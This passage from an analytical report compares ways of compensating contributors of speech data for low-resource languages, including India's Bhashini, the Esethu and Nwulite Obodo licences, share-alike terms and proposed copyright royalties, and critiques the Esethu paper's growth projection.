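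In April 2024 Bhashini's chief executive, Amitabh Nag, announced that the mission would start charging for many of its services. According to CDO Magazine's *Indian Govt AI Translation Platform Bhashini Gears Up for Monetization* (2024), customers had already placed orders worth crores of rupees (a crore is ten million). Charging government departments and companies may be a sensible way to pay for the servers, but BhashaDaan's volunteers have no claim on the income because they gave up their rights under CC0.

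Bhashini Samudaye, whose name means "community", offers access instead of money. NeGD announced that it had more than 10,000 contributors, a figure that counts organisations as well as individuals. Construction World's *Bhashini Samudaye Onboards Over 10,000 Contributors* lists what members can do:

- use language resources to train AI models
- help to create datasets, models and glossaries for particular subjects
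- take part in data collection and annotation tasks, which are also meant to build their skills

Neither announcement mentions pay. The first item is much more valuable to a start-up with engineers and computers than to a Santali speaker with only a phone. The government has also made larger promises. At an event in January 2026, the ministry spoke of "shared ownership of public digital infrastructure", according to The Morung Express' *BHASHINI provides AI language services to citizens towards full ‘societal inclusivity’*. The Press Information Bureau (2026) reported that the sessions included partner feedback aimed at strengthening "participatory governance". Neither account mentions a vote, a board seat or a share of income, the usual marks of ownership.

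### The Esethu licence

The Esethu licence, published in 2025, is an attempt to make foreign companies pay for new recordings. Rajab and colleagues, who include staff of the South African research lab Lelapa AI and the transcription company Way With Words, objected to open licences, as Te Hiku did, but also thought that paywalls could shut out African researchers. An earlier project had collected more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a Namibian dialect of Oshiwambo, with English translations. It could not release them because there was no licence designed with Africa in mind that would benefit the people who created the data.

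Under Esethu, anyone may use the data for research and other non-commercial purposes under a Creative Commons licence, as long as they give credit and share adapted versions on the same terms. A company that wants to use the data commercially must apply for a separate licence, which is free for African companies. Others pay a fee. The owners "may permit" commercial use, so they can also refuse, even if the applicant is African.

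A company counts as African if it meets either of two tests:

1. It is registered in an African country and has its headquarters there.
2. It operates outside Africa, but its largest shareholding is African.

The second test is meant to include Africans who run businesses abroad. Both tests leave gaps. An American company's subsidiary would pass the first test if it were registered and headquartered in Nairobi. A start-up founded by isiXhosa speakers in Cape Town could fail both if it registered in the United States to attract investors and an American fund became its largest shareholder. The owners could use their right to refuse the subsidiary, but they would have to make an exception for the start-up.

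Under the commercial agreement, all income goes to one of the two contracting parties, which must spend it on producing more data. Rajab and colleagues want this to provide fairly paid work for speakers. The parties may spend the money on isiXhosa or, if both agree, on another African language. In the published extracts, isiXhosa speakers have no vote on this choice. The first speakers also get no further payment unless the organisers hire them again. Since the income may be used only to produce data, other money must cover the cost of finding customers and pursuing companies that break the terms.

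### The first Esethu dataset

The first dataset under the licence has ten hours of isiXhosa read by four men and four women, whom the organisers also asked to say numbers in isiXhosa. Rajab and colleagues say they paid the speakers a fair rate, but do not publish it. All eight were aged between 18 and 40, and six were born in the Eastern Cape.

To show that the data was useful, the researchers trained a speech recogniser from Meta on recordings by four of the speakers. Its word error rate on recordings by two others fell from 35.6% to 31.0%. This is a modest improvement on a very small test of 26 recordings, lasting 40 minutes in all. At the dataset's average speaking rate, 40 minutes is about 2,600 words, so the trained model made roughly 120 fewer errors.

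The researchers also trained for five, ten and fifteen passes through the data and reported the best of the three results on the same test set, which tends to make the outcome look better than it is. They found statistically significant reductions in wrongly inserted and substituted words, but their published values correspond to a comparison of only four pairs of figures. The data probably helps, as extra training data usually does, but two speakers are too few to show how much it would help isiXhosa speakers in general.

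### The growth projection

Rajab and colleagues project that licence fees could increase the dataset from 10 hours to 893 in twelve months. They assume that monthly revenue starts at 1% of what the first dataset cost to create and grows by 20% each quarter, with all of it paying for new recordings. Read plainly, those assumptions give a much smaller result:

| Months | Monthly revenue, as a share of initial cost | Total for the quarter |
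|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 1.00% | 3.00% |
| 4–6 | 1.20% | 3.60% |
| 7–9 | 1.44% | 4.32% |
| 10–12 | 1.73% | 5.18% |
| Whole year | | 16.1% |

16% of the cost of the first ten hours would buy 1.6 more hours. That is roughly one extra speaker, since the first eight speakers recorded an average of 1.25 hours each.

Other readings of the assumptions help only a little. If revenue is a percentage of the value of the growing dataset, so that each new hour brings in more money, the year ends with 11.7 hours. If revenue grows by 20% every month instead of every quarter, the year ends with 14 hours.

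Reaching 893 hours would take revenue of about 88 times the initial cost, or nearly 550 times what the plain reading gives. The total could reach 893 hours if about 550 foreign companies each paid the assumed fee from the first month, if revenue grew fourteenfold every quarter, or if recording became several hundred times cheaper. The caption of the projection chart attributes the growth to reinvested licence revenue. Neither the caption nor the text gives a number of customers, a fee or a cost per hour.

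The rest of the projection is more consistent. Rajab and colleagues expect 100 speakers by April, 300 by July and 700 by the end, with one, two and then four full-time transcribers. At 1.25 hours each, 700 speakers would record 875 hours, close to the projected 893. The paper describes the growth from 10 to 893 hours as approximately fiftyfold, but it is 89-fold. It reports no licence sale that would fund this growth, and the first eight speakers were paid before there were any customers.

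Esethu will also find it hard to make sales. Marivate, who co-created Esethu, and colleagues praise it for reinvesting its revenue, but they released their own dataset, Swivuriso, under CC BY. Any company may use its roughly 500 hours of isiXhosa free of charge. A foreign company has little reason to pay Esethu for ten more hours, and the Gates-led coalition has promised further African data under open licences. Esethu would have a better chance of selling recordings that are unavailable elsewhere, such as those of a rare dialect or medical conversations.

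### The Nwulite Obodo licence

Esethu's creators took some of their ideas from the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, or NOODL, which Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino designed with colleagues at African universities. According to *NOODL* (Tarkowski, 2026), a review commissioned by the Mozilla Foundation, everyone must credit the source and share adapted versions on the same terms. Users in Africa and other developing countries (any that the World Bank does not class as high-income) have no further obligations to the provider. Users elsewhere must first deliver a benefit that the provider has chosen, such as money, computing time, training or a part in developing the product.

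The two licences treat the same users quite differently:

| User | Esethu | Nwulite Obodo |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian company | Free, after applying | Free |
| Indian or Chinese company | Fee | Free |
| American company | Fee | Benefit before use |
| German university doing research | Free | Benefit before use |

Tarkowski criticises the Nwulite Obodo licence for exempting China, which has some of the world's largest AI companies. Lelapa AI raised a related point when the drafters consulted on the licence, arguing that it should distinguish between Africa and everyone else, and later made that distinction in Esethu. But Nwulite Obodo also burdens university researchers in rich countries, who may have no budget to provide a benefit in return and would probably use other data.

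The sources disagree about whether the Nwulite Obodo licence restricts commercial use. Tarkowski finds no general restriction. CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi that worked on the licence, describes commercial use in *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* as "restricted to markets outside Africa or developing regions". It adds that African users may pass the data on only within Africa or to other developing countries. A small company in Kisumu would need a clear answer before building a product, and the dataset's provider could give one in writing.

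By April 2026, the only dataset to have used the licence was DhoNam, a collection of speech in Dholuo, which about five million people in Kenya speak. CIPIT's *NOODL* dates this first use to 2025. Lilian Wanzare, who also led the AfriVoices-KE paper, ran the work at Maseno University. People involved in creating the dataset attended workshops on how to share it and chose the licence themselves, which gave them more say than Esethu's speakers appear to have had. Okorie had noticed at similar workshops that many people working on language technology used open licences without fully understanding them.

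Tarkowski cites no case of a user delivering a benefit, considers the benefit-sharing rules underdeveloped, and doubts whether a community could do much if a company ignored them. The licence comes with a "split sheet" on which organisers can record each contributor's role and percentage share. They could use it to divide a payment fairly if someone made one.

The licence may achieve most by obliging companies in rich countries to contact the community before they use the data. Even a company that offers only training would have to learn who recorded the speech. This requirement could also put companies off. Someone has to answer their messages, agree on a benefit and check that it arrives, and many small projects have no staff for this after their grant ends.

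### Share-alike terms

The simplest way to ask data users for something in return is a share-alike or "copyleft" licence, which requires anyone who distributes an adapted version to do so on the same terms. Kaur and colleagues recommend copyleft for publicly funded data in India and suggest exploring revenue sharing between contributors and the companies that use such data. They cite AI4Bharat as an organisation that already uses copyleft, though its largest speech collection, IndicVoices, is under CC BY, which has no share-alike requirement.

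Under share-alike terms, a company that corrects 1,000 transcripts and publishes them must let everyone use the corrections, but it does not have to pay. If it keeps them private and sells only a transcription service, it owes nothing. Kaur and colleagues add that a research group has no meaningful recourse when a company breaks the terms inside a closed product. Careful companies then take on the burden of complying while others ignore the terms. Nwulite Obodo and the non-commercial part of Esethu both include share-alike terms, so they have the same weakness. Anyone can download the isiXhosa dataset without paying, and hidden commercial use of it is as hard to detect as with any open release.

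### India's proposed royalties

Esethu and Nwulite Obodo depend on users accepting a licence. India's government has considered making developers pay by law. Its 2025 working paper on generative AI and copyright proposes a compulsory licence, which Kaur and colleagues summarise:

- Developers could train AI on any copyrighted work they had obtained lawfully, without asking the owner.
- Owners would have a legal right to payment, at rates set by a government-appointed committee.
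- A new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, would distribute the money. Its members would be associations of rights holders.
- Developers who already sell systems trained on copyrighted works would pay for past use too.

Kaur and colleagues expect trouble with almost every step, including setting fair rates, collecting from foreign companies and finding the owners of unregistered works. Writers in small languages are probably the least likely to belong to an association that could claim payment for them. When Kaur and colleagues wrote, the paper was still open for comments and no developer had paid.

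The proposal would do little for people who donate speech, because it would pay copyright owners for the use of their works and does not cover voices themselves. A transcript or sound recording may count as a work, but BhashaDaan's contributors have given up their copyright. Developers who use IndicVoices already have permission under CC BY and would have no reason to pay. If a farmer's radio interview ended up in a training set, the broadcaster might be paid, but the farmer would not.

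A royalty for voices would need a different rule, perhaps a levy on companies that sell speech services in a language, with the proceeds going to new recordings in that language. The levy would apply equally to companies that scraped their data and companies that licensed it, so nobody would need to detect which dataset a company had used.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who receives | What has moved so far |
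|---|---|---|---|
| Badge (BhashaDaan) | The Indian state, which runs the site | Volunteers | No money |
| Certificates and vouchers (Puno Quechua) | Probably research grants | Participants | Vouchers of unpublished value |
| Wages (IndicVoices, AfriVoices-KE) | Government and foundations | Speakers and transcribers | Payments to thousands of people |
| Free tools and access (Bhashini, Aina) | Governments | Users, start-ups and researchers | Public spending, but no payments to donors |
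| Licence fee (Esethu) | Non-African companies | Speakers hired for new recordings | No reported sale |
| Benefit before use (Nwulite Obodo) | Users in high-income countries | The community, as the provider decides | No reported benefit |
| Compulsory royalty (India) | AI developers | Copyright owners | Nothing, as it is a proposal |

### Why people contribute

Many people record speech without pay, or for the chance of a prize, as in Te Hiku's competition. Most give little time, though. In the Finnish, Catalan and Latvian campaigns, volunteers averaged ten minutes or less.

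Paid contributors usually record more speech. Speakers in AfriVoices-KE averaged 38 minutes each. Mbogho and colleagues, who paid small stipends from a Lacuna Fund grant, collected 268 hours of speech in Kidaw'ida, Kalenjin and Dholuo from 109 people, or about two and a half hours each. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of pay, because organisers also decide how much to ask of each person. The extra hours also came with less variety among speakers, as just 24 people recorded all 56 hours of Kidaw'ida.

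Mbogho and colleagues conclude that many people are keen to promote and preserve their languages, but that wider participation needs funding, especially to build a large dataset quickly. Community members were excited at first but often unwilling to take part for long. Their conclusion is a judgement after a year of work, not an experimental result, but the steep drop in participation in the Puno Quechua campaign fits it.

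The evidence for other motives is also indirect. A linguist on the IndicVoices team told Kaur and colleagues that, besides the money, many contributors cared about preserving their language and making things such as YouTube videos easier to understand. But IndicVoices paid its speakers, so her account cannot show how many would have taken part without pay.

Recognition works best as a reward for people who can use it. Mbogho and colleagues describe a project in ten African languages whose annotators, members of the Masakhane research network, worked without pay and became co-authors of the paper. Co-authorship helps a student applying for a research post but is almost worthless to a farmer.

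Unpaid appeals suit short tasks in languages that have many literate speakers with some spare time and a broadcaster willing to advertise. They work poorly for transcription, long sessions and places where losing half a day means losing income. Love of the language is a weak excuse for not paying, since people who would help for free still use their own time and mobile data. Marivate argues that communities often supply intensive annotation work without matching recognition, money or influence over the models.

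Organisers could test the effect of payment by offering a flat fee in some districts, a rate per validated hour in others and no money in a third group, while keeping the prompts and advertising the same. They could then compare the number of speakers, their ages and education, and the share of recordings reviewers reject, to see whether payment brings in people the unpaid campaign misses or only more speech from the people it already reaches.
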